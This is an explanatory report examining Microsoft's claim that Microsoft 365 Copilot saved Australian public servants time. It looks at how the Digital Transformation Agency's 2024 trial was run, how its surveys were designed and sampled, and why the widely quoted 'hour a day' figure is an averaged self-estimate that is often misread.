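# Microsoft's report of Copilot productivity gains among Australian public servants

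## What did Microsoft report, and on what basis?

On 23 October 2024 Microsoft reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its paid AI assistant for office work, had brought "significant productivity gains" to Australian public servants. Vivek Puthucode, Microsoft's general manager for the public sector in Australia and New Zealand, made the claim in a post on the company's news site, *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants* (2024). He based it on a government evaluation of a six-month trial, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) released the same day, and offered no study of these workers by Microsoft itself.

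Puthucode interpreted the evaluation as showing that staff liked Copilot, that it made them more productive, and that it could make workplaces more inclusive. He wrote that 86 per cent of participants wanted to keep using the tool, and that participants reported saving up to an hour a day on summarising, drafting and searching for information. But he also wrote that only a third of participants used Copilot daily, and that some worried about data security, their jobs, or losing skills such as writing.

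Much of the rest is advice to employers, in which Puthucode went beyond the trial's findings. He predicted in 2024 that both use and time savings would keep improving as staff received more training. He cited the Work Trend Index, a research series on work by Microsoft, which sells the Copilot licences. It found that the most advanced AI users were 37 per cent more likely to have had training in writing requests, but keen users may simply seek out training. The trial did find a link between training and confidence. The Digital Transformation Agency reported that 75 per cent of people with three or more forms of training felt confident using Copilot, 28 percentage points more than among people with only one. That doesn't show that training increases time savings, though Puthucode's prediction may turn out to be right.

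### The public service and the trial

The Australian Public Service (APS) is the staff of Australia's federal departments and agencies. It had 198,529 people in 102 agencies at 30 June 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *APS at a glance*. The Commission's *APS Remuneration Data 31 December 2025* gives a figure from nearer the trial, 182,185 in December 2024, which would make the roughly 7,600 people who received Copilot about 4 per cent of the service.

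Nearly all of these people are employed on a single scale of grades. According to a guide from the Veterans' Employment Program, staff at APS 1 and 2 follow set procedures under close guidance. Staff at APS 3 and 4 apply established policy and may deal with the public, and those at APS 5 and 6 give specialist advice or run projects with more independence. Above them are the two Executive Levels. EL 1 staff usually lead a team or work as senior specialists, while EL 2 staff take on major programs and strategic advice. The Senior Executive Service (SES) is at the top. In the commission's 2025 figures, APS 3 to 6 made up about 63 per cent of the workforce, the Executive Levels just under 30 per cent, and the SES less than 2 per cent.

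Grade matters to a study of Copilot because the work differs so much between grades. In the Australian Public Service Commission's *Work level standards*, the typical duties of an APS 3 include drafting replies to straightforward queries, searching databases, and preparing draft policy documents for more senior staff to review. Copilot is meant to help with much the same tasks. These duties also mean that someone else usually has to read a junior officer's draft, which matters when assessing whether the organisation has saved any time.

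The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the government on digital strategy, policy and standards, including the buying of technology. It coordinated the trial and hired Nous Group, a consultancy, to evaluate it. Puthucode called the evaluation independent, and it seems to have been independent of Microsoft. The company supplied the product and trained staff to use it, but it was only an observer on the board that governed the trial, and the DTA took outside advice on conflicts of interest before settling the board's terms. Independence from the government is less clear. According to the DTA's *Appendix A*, the agency designed the evaluation's objectives, and a government committee on AI endorsed the survey content and the final reports. The government, which bought the licences, therefore helped set the questions, though none of this suggests that anyone distorted the findings.

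On 16 November 2023, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in San Francisco during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and told him that the Australian government would test Copilot for six months. The Prime Minister's release, *Australian Government collaboration with Microsoft on artificial intelligence*, gives the reasons for the trial: to explore safe and responsible use of generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request), to let staff find new ways of working, and ultimately to deliver better services. The finance minister added that a controlled pilot would let the government learn with little disruption to existing work. The release also describes at some length Microsoft's recently announced A$5 billion investment in Australian data centres. It presented the trial as making Australia a leader in adopting AI "that increases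 productivity", although the trial had not yet tested whether Copilot did so.

The DTA trialled Copilot as a stand-in for generative AI in general. Its features resembled those of other products on the market, many agencies already used the Microsoft applications it worked in, and an existing purchasing agreement made licences quick to obtain. The DTA acknowledged that other tools shared some of these traits and that it had chosen Copilot because the timetable was short. IDM's *Copilot not in the box seat for Government AI says DTA* reports that Lisa Jansen, then an acting general manager at the DTA, told an industry briefing that this was "just a limited trial" with no commitment to invest further.

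### How Copilot answers a request

Copilot has two main parts: a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it, and a search system that supplies the model with material from the user's workplace. Suppose a policy officer, working in Word, asks for a one-page brief on a grants program. Going by the accounts of the DTA and Microsoft, this is what happens:

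1. The officer's request, known as the prompt, goes to Copilot. It does not go straight to the language model.
2. Copilot looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects a user's emails, files, meetings, chats, calendar and contacts. It might find last year's brief and the transcript of a recent meeting. It can search the web as well, if the settings allow.
3. Copilot adds what it has found to the officer's words and sends this enlarged prompt to the language model.
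4. The model generates a reply and sends it back to Copilot.
5. Copilot consults Graph again and runs checks on security, compliance and privacy. The draft then appears in Word, where the officer can keep it, edit it or throw it away.

Microsoft calls the second and third steps grounding. The model has not been trained on the department's files (Microsoft states that it does not train public models on customers' data). The prompt must therefore contain any information about the grants program that the model uses, so a good answer depends on a good search. The officer may get a vague, general reply if Copilot finds nothing relevant, and the reply can be out of date if the officer points Copilot at an old version of a file.

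Microsoft describes the checks in the last step as responsible AI checks and reviews of security, compliance and privacy. They do not guarantee that the brief is correct, and Microsoft's guidance tells users to look at the sources and confirm important details before acting on them.

Copilot searches only what the person asking is already allowed to open, so an agency's protection is only as good as its existing access settings. For example, a manager might once have saved a spreadsheet of performance ratings in a folder open to the whole department. For years hardly anyone would have come across it, because they would have needed to know where to look. With Copilot, a colleague who asks an innocent question about the team could receive a line from that spreadsheet in the answer. Copilot would have broken no rule, since the colleague always had access, but it would have exposed a file that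 was protected only by being hard to find.

Puthucode argued that Copilot need not add to the risk and "can proactively work to preserve the privacy and security of sensitive information". That seems right for an agency whose permissions are in order. An agency with years of carelessly shared folders needs to correct who has access to them first, and Microsoft directs administrators to tools for this, such as Restricted SharePoint Search (SharePoint is its system for shared files). Permissions also affect how useful Copilot is. Two officers asking the same question can get different answers because their permissions let Copilot search different files, and a new starter with access to very little will get less out of it than a colleague who has been in the branch for ten years.

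### The paid product and Copilot Chat

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, which causes confusion. The trial covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which requires paid licences that an organisation assigns to particular staff. Copilot Chat is a separate AI chat service included in an organisation's ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription. There is also a free consumer version called Microsoft Copilot, but some of Microsoft's support pages now use that name for the paid workplace licence too.

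The main difference between Copilot Chat and the paid licence is access to work data. Copilot Chat answers from the web and from files that the user uploads. With the paid licence, Copilot can also draw on the user's meetings, emails, chats and stored documents. An officer can upload a report to Copilot Chat and ask for a summary, but needs the paid licence to ask what the team decided last Tuesday. The application someone is using is no longer a reliable guide to which product they have, because by 2026 Microsoft included Copilot in Outlook for people without the paid licence, and some of them had it in other applications as well. Paying users also get faster and more reliable service at busy times, and fuller access to agents (assistants that carry out a task in several steps), including ones for research and data analysis.

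In 2024 Microsoft also offered a free web version, previously called Bing Chat, which had no access to an organisation's internal information. The DTA left it out of the evaluation, so the results Puthucode cited concern only the paid product, and an agency can't assume that a free chat service would produce the same results.

They also concern the paid product in early 2024, a few months after its launch. At that time Copilot drafted documents and emails, summarised meetings, suggested follow-up actions and helped with spreadsheets. Puthucode counted more than 60 updates during the six-month trial, and the pace has not slowed since. In September 2026 Microsoft relaunched the Copilot app with a tool for building small programs from plain-language descriptions. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the relaunch also included Autopilot, an agent that keeps working while its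 user is away. Two months later *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced the general release of a new starting screen, where staff can ask a quick question or hand over an entire piece of work to an agent named Cowork. They can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, or let Copilot pick one. The 2024 results, good or bad, should not be assumed to hold for this product, because some of the old faults may be gone, and so may the conditions under which people reported savings.

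### Productivity and time saved

Productivity is output per unit of input. In office work the input is usually hours, so productivity is the amount of work done divided by the hours it took. Time saved on a task relates to the hours, and it changes productivity only under certain conditions.

In an invented example, an officer writes ten briefs in a 40-hour week, and Copilot then saves an hour a day, or five hours a week. If the ten briefs are just as good and now take 35 hours, productivity has risen by about 14 per cent. The rise is the same if the officer works the full 40 hours and writes between eleven and twelve briefs. But if the officer spends the spare hours on work nobody needs, the department still gets ten briefs for 40 hours of pay, and its productivity hasn't changed. If the officer's supervisor spends three extra hours a week correcting the drafts, the officer can truthfully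 report saving five hours, but the two of them together have saved only two. A full account would also include the cost of the licence, which is another input.

Public sector productivity is also hard to measure because most government output has no price and often no natural unit. Ten briefs that helped a minister decide something are worth more than twelve that didn't, but counting documents or hours wouldn't show the difference.

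The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) asked Nous to look at productivity under four headings: efficiency, the quality of output, improvements to processes, and the ability of agencies to deliver on their priorities. The list has no single definition of productivity behind it, and a gain under one heading may not bring a gain under another. For example, an agency might produce documents faster without getting any closer to its priorities. The hour a day belongs under efficiency, and workers estimated it themselves; nobody timed them. The DTA's *Evaluation findings* also reports that the need to verify and edit Copilot's output "negated some of the efficiency savings".

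Puthucode wrote that 40 per cent of participants used the time they saved for more valuable work, such as mentoring colleagues or strategic planning. If they did, the saved hours could lead to better government, but this figure too rests on what participants said about themselves. An analyst at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, summarised the same trial more carefully two years later. The OECD's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) describes the improvements as "perceived" and the time savings as "estimated" by participants.

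## How was the trial run and evaluated?

The trial ran from 1 January to 30 June 2024. The DTA chose Copilot largely because agencies could add it quickly under the government's existing contract with Microsoft. According to iTnews' *DTA negotiates Copilot access in next Microsoft agreement*, that contract dated from 2019 and covered 180,000 Microsoft Office licences, nearly one for every APS employee.

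The DTA tested no rival product alongside Copilot. Information Age's *Government defends Microsoft AI Copilot deal* reports that Trellis Data, a Canberra AI company, complained to a Senate committee in May 2024 that the government had dropped it in favour of Copilot when it was days away from signing a government contract. The DTA's *2024-25 Budget Estimates Briefing Pack* (2024) states that the agency could find no evidence for this.

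### Who received Copilot, and when

Agencies volunteered for the trial and obtained their licences through the DTA. Each agency then gave Copilot to staff who had volunteered or whom it had picked. The DTA did not use a lottery to allocate licences, but its *Appendix B*, which sets out the evaluation's methods, states that the DTA encouraged agencies to spread them across grades and job types.

To take part, agencies had to supply data for the evaluation. They also had to assess the privacy risks before giving staff the tool, according to the DTA's *Copilot trial evaluation briefing*. The trade publication FST Media reported that participants had to complete learning modules and knowledge checks.

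The Department of Defence and Services Australia, two of the largest federal employers, stayed out of the trial at first, according to InnovationAus' *APS heavyweights sit out Microsoft Copilot trial*. Services Australia, which runs Medicare and the welfare payments service Centrelink, joined only weeks before the trial was due to end, according to InnovationAus' *Services Aus finally enlists in APS Copilot trial*.

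The other agencies received their licences between 1 January and 1 April, and some didn't hand them out until they had finished their own security checks. Officers in the earliest agencies could therefore have used Copilot for almost six months, but those whose agencies received licences on 1 April had three at most. They may also have used slightly different versions, because agencies installed Microsoft's updates at different times and sometimes not at all. The DTA acknowledged that this made it difficult to tell whether participants were judging Copilot itself or the way their agency had set it up.

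### How many people took part

The DTA kept the cost of the trial confidential, reasoning that the number of licences was already public, so anyone who knew the total cost could work out the price per licence. However, the DTA has published several conflicting figures for the number of licences.

When the DTA released the evaluation, it said the trial covered over 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies, and Microsoft used much the same numbers. But the official summary, the DTA's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), refers to "nearly 5,765" licences in 56 agencies. An appendix to the full report says the DTA distributed "over 7,769" licences across almost 60 agencies. The list of participating agencies includes only 45 and omits at least two whose staff answered the final survey.

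There seems to be no official explanation for the difference between the two licence counts. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial leader to direct DTA AI strategy* describes the trial as 7,769 licences across 5,765 users, which would make sense if many licences had changed hands or sat unused. But the DTA's own documents give 5,765 as the number of licences and put the number of staff above 7,600. Growth during the trial doesn't explain the gap either, because InnovationAus was already reporting more than 7,400 participants at an early stage, and the DTA counted almost 7,700 in May.

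### What evidence the evaluators gathered

The evaluation relied mainly on three surveys of participants.

| Survey | Open in 2024 | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-use | 29 February to 11 April | 1,556 |
| Pulse (midway) | 3 to 17 May | 1,159 |
| Post-use | 2 to 12 July | 831 |

The "pre-use" survey opened two months after the trial began. Some respondents could have been using Copilot for weeks by then, so the expectations they reported may partly reflect experience. Staff at agencies that joined late may have missed the survey altogether.

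Only 330 people answered both the first survey and the last, perhaps partly because the mix of agencies changed a lot in between. The DTA's *Appendix C* shows that the Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation supplied 100 responses to the first survey and none to the last, while the Department of Finance rose from fewer than five responses to 107. Comparing all the responses to each survey would therefore have meant comparing different workplaces, so the evaluators sensibly used the 330 instead.

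The evaluators could use this smaller group to check whether Copilot had met expectations. For example, the DTA reported that 75 per cent had expected Copilot to speed up their tasks and 74 per cent later agreed that it had. The evaluators used a t-test, a standard check on whether a difference between two sets of answers is larger than chance would usually produce. But both sets of answers were opinions, because the repeated questions covered general sentiment, expected benefits and confidence in using Copilot, and none measured how long a piece of work took before and after.

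The focus on opinion began with the evaluation's design. One of the DTA's objectives was to determine whether Copilot benefits productivity. Nous reworded this as "What are the perceived productivity benefits of Copilot?" in its list of questions to guide the work. Surveys can answer that question reasonably well, but determining whether Copilot benefits productivity requires some measure of the work itself. The final survey asked participants how many hours a day Copilot had saved them on various tasks, but their answers were estimates.

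The DTA interviewed 24 participants, and Nous ran 17 focus groups with people in different types of job. Nous also interviewed selected agencies, eight according to the summary and nine according to the full report. It used its own generative AI tools to search the transcripts for themes, but people were responsible for the findings. The evaluators also had a register of technical problems, to which 11 agencies contributed, and some agencies' own studies of Copilot. The summary counts six such studies, while the full report names four agencies that provided results. In all, at least 2,000 people contributed to the evaluation.

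Those agency studies may have reduced the number of responses to the main evaluation. Many participants had already answered questions from their own employer, and the DTA thought they had grown tired of being evaluated. The final survey was also open for only 11 days, compared with six weeks for the first.

### What the margin of error covers

The 831 responses to the final survey represent about 14 per cent of participants if there were 5,765 of them, or about 11 per cent if there were 7,769. The DTA described the sample as large enough for a margin of error within 5 percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The standard formula gives a better figure than that:

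1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 831) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The 1.96 corresponds to the 95 per cent confidence level, and the 0.5 assumes that opinion is evenly split, which gives the widest margin. For the 86 per cent who wanted to keep using Copilot, the margin gives a range of about 83 to 89 per cent. It is much wider for small groups, at about 15 points for the 43 senior executives who answered the question.

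The margin of error formula assumes that the 831 people were a random sample of all participants, but participants chose whether to reply. Suppose there were 5,765 participants and only half of those who didn't reply wanted to keep Copilot. The figure for the whole trial would then be about 55 per cent, far below the bottom of the range. The 50 per cent is invented, because nobody knows what the non-respondents thought, but the margin of error doesn't rule it out. More responses from the same sort of people would narrow the margin without making the estimate more accurate.

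Sampling error does not include mistakes in people's answers. If everyone who had saved half an hour remembered it as an hour, a survey of every participant would have no sampling error but would still give double the real saving. The DTA recognised that people might overestimate or underestimate the time they had saved, and it compared the results with other studies where it could. This check is useful, but weak if the other studies also relied on people's own estimates.

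### Who was missing

The people in the trial may also not have represented the public service as a whole. The DTA accepted that this problem, known as selection bias, was likely, and its figures for the final survey show how far the respondents differed from the workforce.

| Group | Share of all APS staff (%) | Share of final survey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SES | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| EL 2 | 9.0 | 20.2 |
| EL 1 | 20.8 | 34.0 |
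| APS 6 | 23.4 | 22.3 |
| APS 5 | 14.7 | 9.6 |
| APS 3-4 | 26.0 | 7.4 |
| APS 1-2 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| *By type of job:* | | |
| ICT and digital | 5.0 | 22.3 |
| Policy | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| Service delivery | 25.5 | 4.0 |

Staff at the Executive Levels and above gave nearly 60 per cent of the responses, although they make up less than a third of the workforce. The evaluators also combined grades APS 3 to 6 into one group, and more than half of its respondents were at APS 6, the most senior of those grades. Fewer than one in five were at APS 3 or 4, compared with about two in five in the workforce. A result for "APS 3-6" is therefore mostly about experienced officers, and it may not hold for the junior staff who handle routine queries and first drafts.

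The largest gap is in service delivery, which means dealing directly with the public over payments, claims and enquiries. About a quarter of the APS does this work. The DTA put its share of survey responses at around 5 per cent, and the table for the final survey gives 4 per cent, or roughly 33 people. The late arrival of Services Australia probably contributed to the shortfall. The evaluators also merged service delivery with policy and project management, which makes those few answers hard to identify in the results. Someone who spends the day on the phone to claimants has fewer long documents to summarise than a policy adviser, so there is little reason to assume that Copilot would save them both the same amount of time.

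The agencies were unevenly represented too. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources provided 142 of the final survey responses, more than any other agency, and DTA staff provided 55. Together these made up almost a quarter of the total. The two agencies jointly led the AI in Government Taskforce, which supported the trial. Most of these respondents probably had nothing to do with the taskforce, but they worked in organisations with an unusual interest in AI.

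In the first survey, 73 per cent of respondents were optimistic about Copilot and 66 per cent were already familiar with generative AI. Enthusiasm can lead people to overrate a tool, though it can also leave them disappointed. Even if they all judged the time saved correctly, those who already knew how to use such tools may have got more out of Copilot than their colleagues would. The results are a better guide for an agency that plans to offer licences to keen volunteers than for one that plans to give Copilot to everybody.

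### The lack of a comparison group

The evaluators did not follow a comparison group of similar staff who worked without Copilot over the same months, so it is hard to separate the tool's effect from other changes. A branch might have finished its briefs faster in June than in April because of Copilot, or because the May budget was over. In the surveys, participants had to imagine how long a task would have taken without Copilot.

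The staggered start could have provided a rough comparison. While the first agencies were using Copilot, staff in agencies still waiting for it could have recorded how long they spent on the same kinds of task. This would have been less reliable than a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool, because agencies that start early may differ from those that start late. But it would still have given the evaluators recorded times to compare with people's impressions.

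Nous, the outside evaluator, probably arrived too late to measure how people had worked before Copilot, though it could still improve the later surveys and the analysis. The DTA drafted the evaluation plan in January and February. In its tender notice, *Evaluation Services*, the DTA sought a supplier to review that draft and estimated a start date of 15 April, four days after the first survey closed and two weeks after the last agencies received their licences.

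### Who controlled the evaluation

The DTA designed the evaluation plan and data collection methods, with advice from the Australian Centre for Evaluation, a unit within the Treasury. Nous finalised the plan, designed the last survey with the taskforce, ran the focus groups, analysed the surveys and prepared the final report. According to slides from the DTA's industry briefing, participants answered the surveys using a Copilot ID issued by their agency, which kept them anonymous to the DTA.

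A Program Board chaired by the DTA oversaw the trial. Fourteen agencies, including the DTA, had votes on the board. It reported to the AI Steering Committee, a government body that approved the evaluation plan. The committee, not the board, reviewed and endorsed the evaluation.

According to the DTA, Microsoft was a non-voting observer on the board and told members about planned features and its progress on problems that agencies had reported. It also trained staff, provided technical support and, before the trial, commissioned an updated security assessment of the products involved. Like any supplier, Microsoft had some influence over how well Copilot worked for participants, but it had no formal say over the findings.

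The DTA confirmed after the release that the evaluators had also not tested the accuracy of Copilot's output or worked out whether its benefits across government outweighed its costs. It later told a parliamentary inquiry that the report did not endorse adopting Copilot in particular. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* records that agencies would have to assess for themselves whether Copilot met their needs and was worth the money.

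## Where does the figure of an hour a day come from?

The figure of an hour a day comes from one question in the final survey of participants, in July 2024. The evaluators asked people to estimate how much time Copilot saved them on nine activities, then averaged the answers for each activity. Summarising information and writing first drafts each averaged about an hour a day. The evaluators did not ask how much time Copilot saved people overall, and they published no total.

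### How the evaluators calculated the averages

The questionnaire, which the Digital Transformation Agency has published, included the question "On average, how many hours per day has Copilot helped you save" for each activity. Participants could choose 0, 0.5–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 or 4+ hours, or answer that Copilot had added time or that their job did not include the activity.

The results appear in a chapter of the full evaluation report, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity*, with a note on the method. The evaluators replaced each bracket with its midpoint, so "0.5–1" became 0.75 hours. They multiplied each midpoint by the number of people who had chosen that bracket, added up the results and divided by the number of respondents:

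average = sum of (midpoint × people in the bracket) ÷ total people

The chapter gives the averages but not the number of people in each bracket. These invented answers from 100 people show how the method works:

| Answer (hours per day) | Midpoint | People | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5–1 | 0.75 | 45 | 33.75 |
| 1–2 | 1.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 2–3 | 2.5 | 7 | 17.5 |
| 3–4 | 3.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
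| **All** | | **100** | **99.25** |

The average is 0.99 hours, the same as the real result for first drafts. But 65 of these 100 people reported saving an hour or less, and 20 of them reported saving nothing. The average is also uncertain because it uses the midpoint of each bracket. If everyone's true saving were at the bottom of their bracket, the average would be 42 minutes, and if everyone's were at the top, it would be 77 minutes.

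The brackets make the figure less reliable. Someone who saved 15 minutes a day had to choose between nothing and a bracket counted as 45 minutes. Someone who saved exactly an hour could choose either "0.5–1" or "1–2", so the evaluators would have counted that hour as either 45 or 90 minutes. That may have happened often, because people tend to estimate in round numbers. The top bracket has no midpoint, and the DTA did not explain what value it used.

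The note on the method also lists different brackets as examples: 0, 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. These can't be hours per day. More than half of respondents reported saving at least half an hour on summarising, and with these brackets each of their answers would have counted as at least 2.5 hours. The average would then have been above 1.25 hours, but the DTA's figure for all respondents is 1.03. The brackets would make more sense as hours per week, since 2.5 hours over five days is half an hour a day. However, the questionnaire and the headings of the results tables all refer to hours per day, and the mismatch seems to have no published explanation. If the evaluators used weekly brackets, the smallest saving anyone could report would count as 30 minutes a day instead of 45.

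### The results for each activity

The DTA gave these averages for the nine activities, in hours per day, with a breakdown by type of job:

| Activity | Responses | All | Corporate | ICT and digital | Policy and programs | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising information | 735 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Writing first drafts | 715 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
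| Preparing meeting minutes | 608 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Searching for information | 718 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Preliminary data analysis | 586 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Preparing slides | 605 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Writing or reviewing code | 393 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Digital communication outside meetings | 680 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
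| Attending meetings | 713 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The corporate group includes finance, human resources and legal staff. The technical group ranges from scientists and engineers to compliance officers.

When the DTA wrote that Copilot saved "up to an hour a day", it was referring to a smaller table that covers only the 330 people who answered both the first and last surveys. The results are much the same, at 1.1 hours for summarising, 1.0 for first drafts, 0.9 for minutes and 0.8 for searching. The web version of this table lists preliminary data analysis twice, once with 0.5 hours and once with 0.6. One of those rows is probably meant to be slides, which are missing. The table also leaves out code and attending meetings.

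"Up to" is a confusing way to describe an average, because some participants must have reported more than an hour. The phrase makes sense only as a comparison between activities, where the highest averages were about an hour and the others were lower. Most people probably saved no time on attending meetings. The smallest saving on the questionnaire counts as 0.75 hours, so the average of 0.37 hours for meetings means that at most about half of respondents reported any saving.

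ICT staff reported saving more time than average on every activity. The DTA wrote that they saved the most on all of them, but technical staff reported slightly higher savings on summarising, searching and code. The gap for summarising is 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, which means very little because respondents answered in brackets at least half an hour wide.

The differences between grades are larger for some tasks:

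| Activity (hours per day) | APS 3–6 | EL 1 | EL 2 | SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising information | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Writing first drafts | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Preparing meeting minutes | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Searching for information | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Preliminary data analysis | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Preparing slides | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
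| Writing or reviewing code | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Digital communication outside meetings | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Attending meetings | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Staff up to EL 1 reported saving about 20 minutes a day more on first drafts than EL 2 staff and senior executives did. The DTA suggested that APS 3 and 4 staff usually take the notes and write the first drafts, and that Copilot probably helps them more because they can't yet do these tasks efficiently. Inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason, though, because EL 1 staff, who are more senior, reported almost exactly the same savings as the APS 3–6 group, more than half of whom were at APS 6. Staff up to EL 1 may just write more first drafts than their managers do.

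The DTA's table by grade gives an overall average of 0.93 hours for first drafts, compared with 0.99 in the table by type of job. The evaluators seem to have averaged the four grades without weighting them by size, so a few dozen senior executives count as much as hundreds of APS 3–6 staff. All nine overall averages in the table by grade fit this calculation. Weighting each grade by its share of survey responses gives about 1.01 hours for first drafts, so the table by type of job is the better guide to the average respondent.

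### People who lost time

Some people said Copilot had added time to a task. According to the DTA, 7 per cent said this about slides, 6 per cent each about data analysis and code, 4 per cent about attending meetings, and 3 per cent each about summarising, drafting, searching and digital communication.

At least some of these people are in the averages. For slides, 7 per cent of 620 respondents is about 43 people. If the evaluators had left them all out, fewer than 600 would have remained, but the table by type of job includes 605. The DTA did not explain how it scored them. The questionnaire had no question about how much time they had lost, so the evaluators had no amount to subtract and may have counted each of them as zero.

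This probably makes little difference to the figure of an hour a day. If everyone who lost time on summarising or drafting had lost 45 minutes a day, subtracting that time would reduce the average by less than two minutes. For slides, the reduction would be about three minutes. A larger uncertainty is whether the people who reported savings had first subtracted the time they spent checking and correcting Copilot's output, since the question included no instruction to do so.

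### What happens when the savings are added up

The DTA drew attention to three activities: summarising, first drafts and searching for information. Their averages come to almost 2.8 hours a day:

1.03 + 0.99 + 0.76 = 2.78

All nine activities come to about 6.3 hours:

1.03 + 0.99 + 0.94 + 0.76 + 0.59 + 0.59 + 0.50 + 0.49 + 0.37 = 6.26

A public servant works roughly seven and a half hours a day. If Copilot had saved the average participant 6.3 of those hours, a day's work would have taken little more than an hour, and the evaluation would be unlikely to have described the benefits as limited to a few tasks.

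Each average covers a different set of people. The average for code is based on answers from 393 people, compared with 735 for summarising, presumably because many jobs involve no coding. Adding the averages together therefore gives a total for a hypothetical worker who does all nine activities.

One way to correct for this is to assume that everyone missing from an average saved no time on that activity. Multiplying each average by its number of responses and adding the results gives about 4,080 hours a day, which is still 4.9 hours for each of the 831 people who answered the survey. The three main activities alone account for 2.4 hours per person. So the problem is mainly the answers themselves, which can't all be literal daily savings.

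One likely reason is that people counted the same time more than once. The questionnaire's description of summarising included minutes, briefs and papers, but preparing minutes and writing first drafts were also listed as separate activities. An officer who saved an hour by using Copilot to turn a meeting transcript into minutes could reasonably have reported that hour under both summarising and preparing minutes. An officer who skipped the meeting and read Copilot's summary might also have reported a saving under attending meetings.

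People may also have answered for a typical day on which they did the task, although they were asked for a daily average. Someone who prepares slides twice a month probably remembers how long the last set took, and is less likely to divide the time saved by the working days in between. Others may have overestimated.

Another of the DTA's results has the same problem. The DTA reported that participants thought Copilot reduced the time they spent on summarising and first drafts by 50 to 70 per cent. If they saved about two hours a day across these activities, and that was 50 to 70 per cent of the time they used to take, the average participant previously spent between three and four hours a day on them. Some policy officers may do that, but it seems too high for a group that included ICT staff, scientists and senior executives. A percentage can't be calculated from the question about hours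 saved alone, so the evaluators must also have used an estimate of how long the work took before, which the chapter does not give.

### Three meanings of "an hour a day"

People have understood the figure as an hour a day on each activity, an hour a day in total, or an hour each time someone does a task. These interpretations can lead to very different estimates of the benefit.

The questionnaire and the tables support reading the figure as an hour a day for each activity, at least for summarising and first drafts. The DTA's official summary is less clear, because "perceived time savings of around an hour a day for these tasks" could refer to each task or to all of them together.

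Puthucode took the figure to be a total, writing of up to an hour a day "over these three activities" and later of "one-hour daily time savings". Several news outlets did much the same. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day in large generative AI* (2024) reported that trial participants saved an average of an hour a day. The headline of InnovationAus' *APS workers saved an hour a day during Copilot trial* made the same claim, but the article says only that "some" public servants had saved up to an hour. The opening sentence of The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* gives up to an hour a day as the total saving, but a table caption further down gives 1.1 hours for summarising alone.

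The survey did not find a total saving of an hour a day, because the evaluators did not add up each person's savings or ask for a total. An hour is much less than participants' answers add up to, which perhaps makes it easier to believe, and it might be close to the truth. The figure can also affect spending decisions. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain needed to justify licence* described the hour as an average daily saving and reasoned that Copilot would pay for itself many times over in any agency where the figure held.

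The figure of an hour per task comes from the Digital Transformation Agency, whose *Executive summary* describes gains of "around an hour when completing one of these 3 activities". Further down, it gives the saving as around an hour a day. If the hour applies to each task, an officer who writes two first drafts a day saves two hours a day, while one who writes a single draft a month averages about three minutes a day.

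The evaluators may have mixed up savings per task and per day partly because they compared their results with agencies' own studies. For example, the DTA cited an Australian Taxation Office finding that Copilot took nearly an hour off data visualisation, which is a saving per task. The survey question clearly asked about an average day, but the implausible totals suggest that many people answered with a particular task in mind, and the published results don't show how many did.

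### Savings on days without the task

The DTA recognised part of this problem. Just before its first table of results, it warned that the figures "likely quote the upper bound of time savings Copilot could contribute", because they assumed that staff did these tasks every day. That assumption matters most, but the warning does not appear in the executive summary, where most readers would have found the figure of an hour a day. The figures are also not strictly an upper bound, since people can underestimate their savings too.

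Suppose an officer saves one hour on every day that she uses Copilot to write a first draft. Her average saving depends on how often that happens:

| Days on which she uses Copilot for a draft | Average saving per working day |
|---|---|
| Every working day | 60 minutes |
| 3 days a week | 36 minutes |
| 1 day a week | 12 minutes |
| 1 day a month (20 working days) | 3 minutes |

An officer who saved one hour a week would average 12 minutes a day, but the questionnaire let her report only zero or at least half an hour. If she chose "0.5–1", the evaluators would have credited her with 45 minutes a day, or 3.75 hours a week. If she chose zero, they would have missed her saving. The brackets could therefore push the average up or down, depending on how occasional users rounded.

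A similar calculation is possible for the whole trial. The DTA found that 32 per cent of respondents used Copilot daily, 46 per cent a few times a week, 21 per cent a few times a month and 1 per cent not at all. Assume that "a few times a week" means half of all working days, that "a few times a month" means three days in 20, and that everyone saves an hour on each day they use Copilot. The average saving per working day is then:

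(0.32 × 60) + (0.46 × 30) + (0.21 × 9) ≈ 35 minutes

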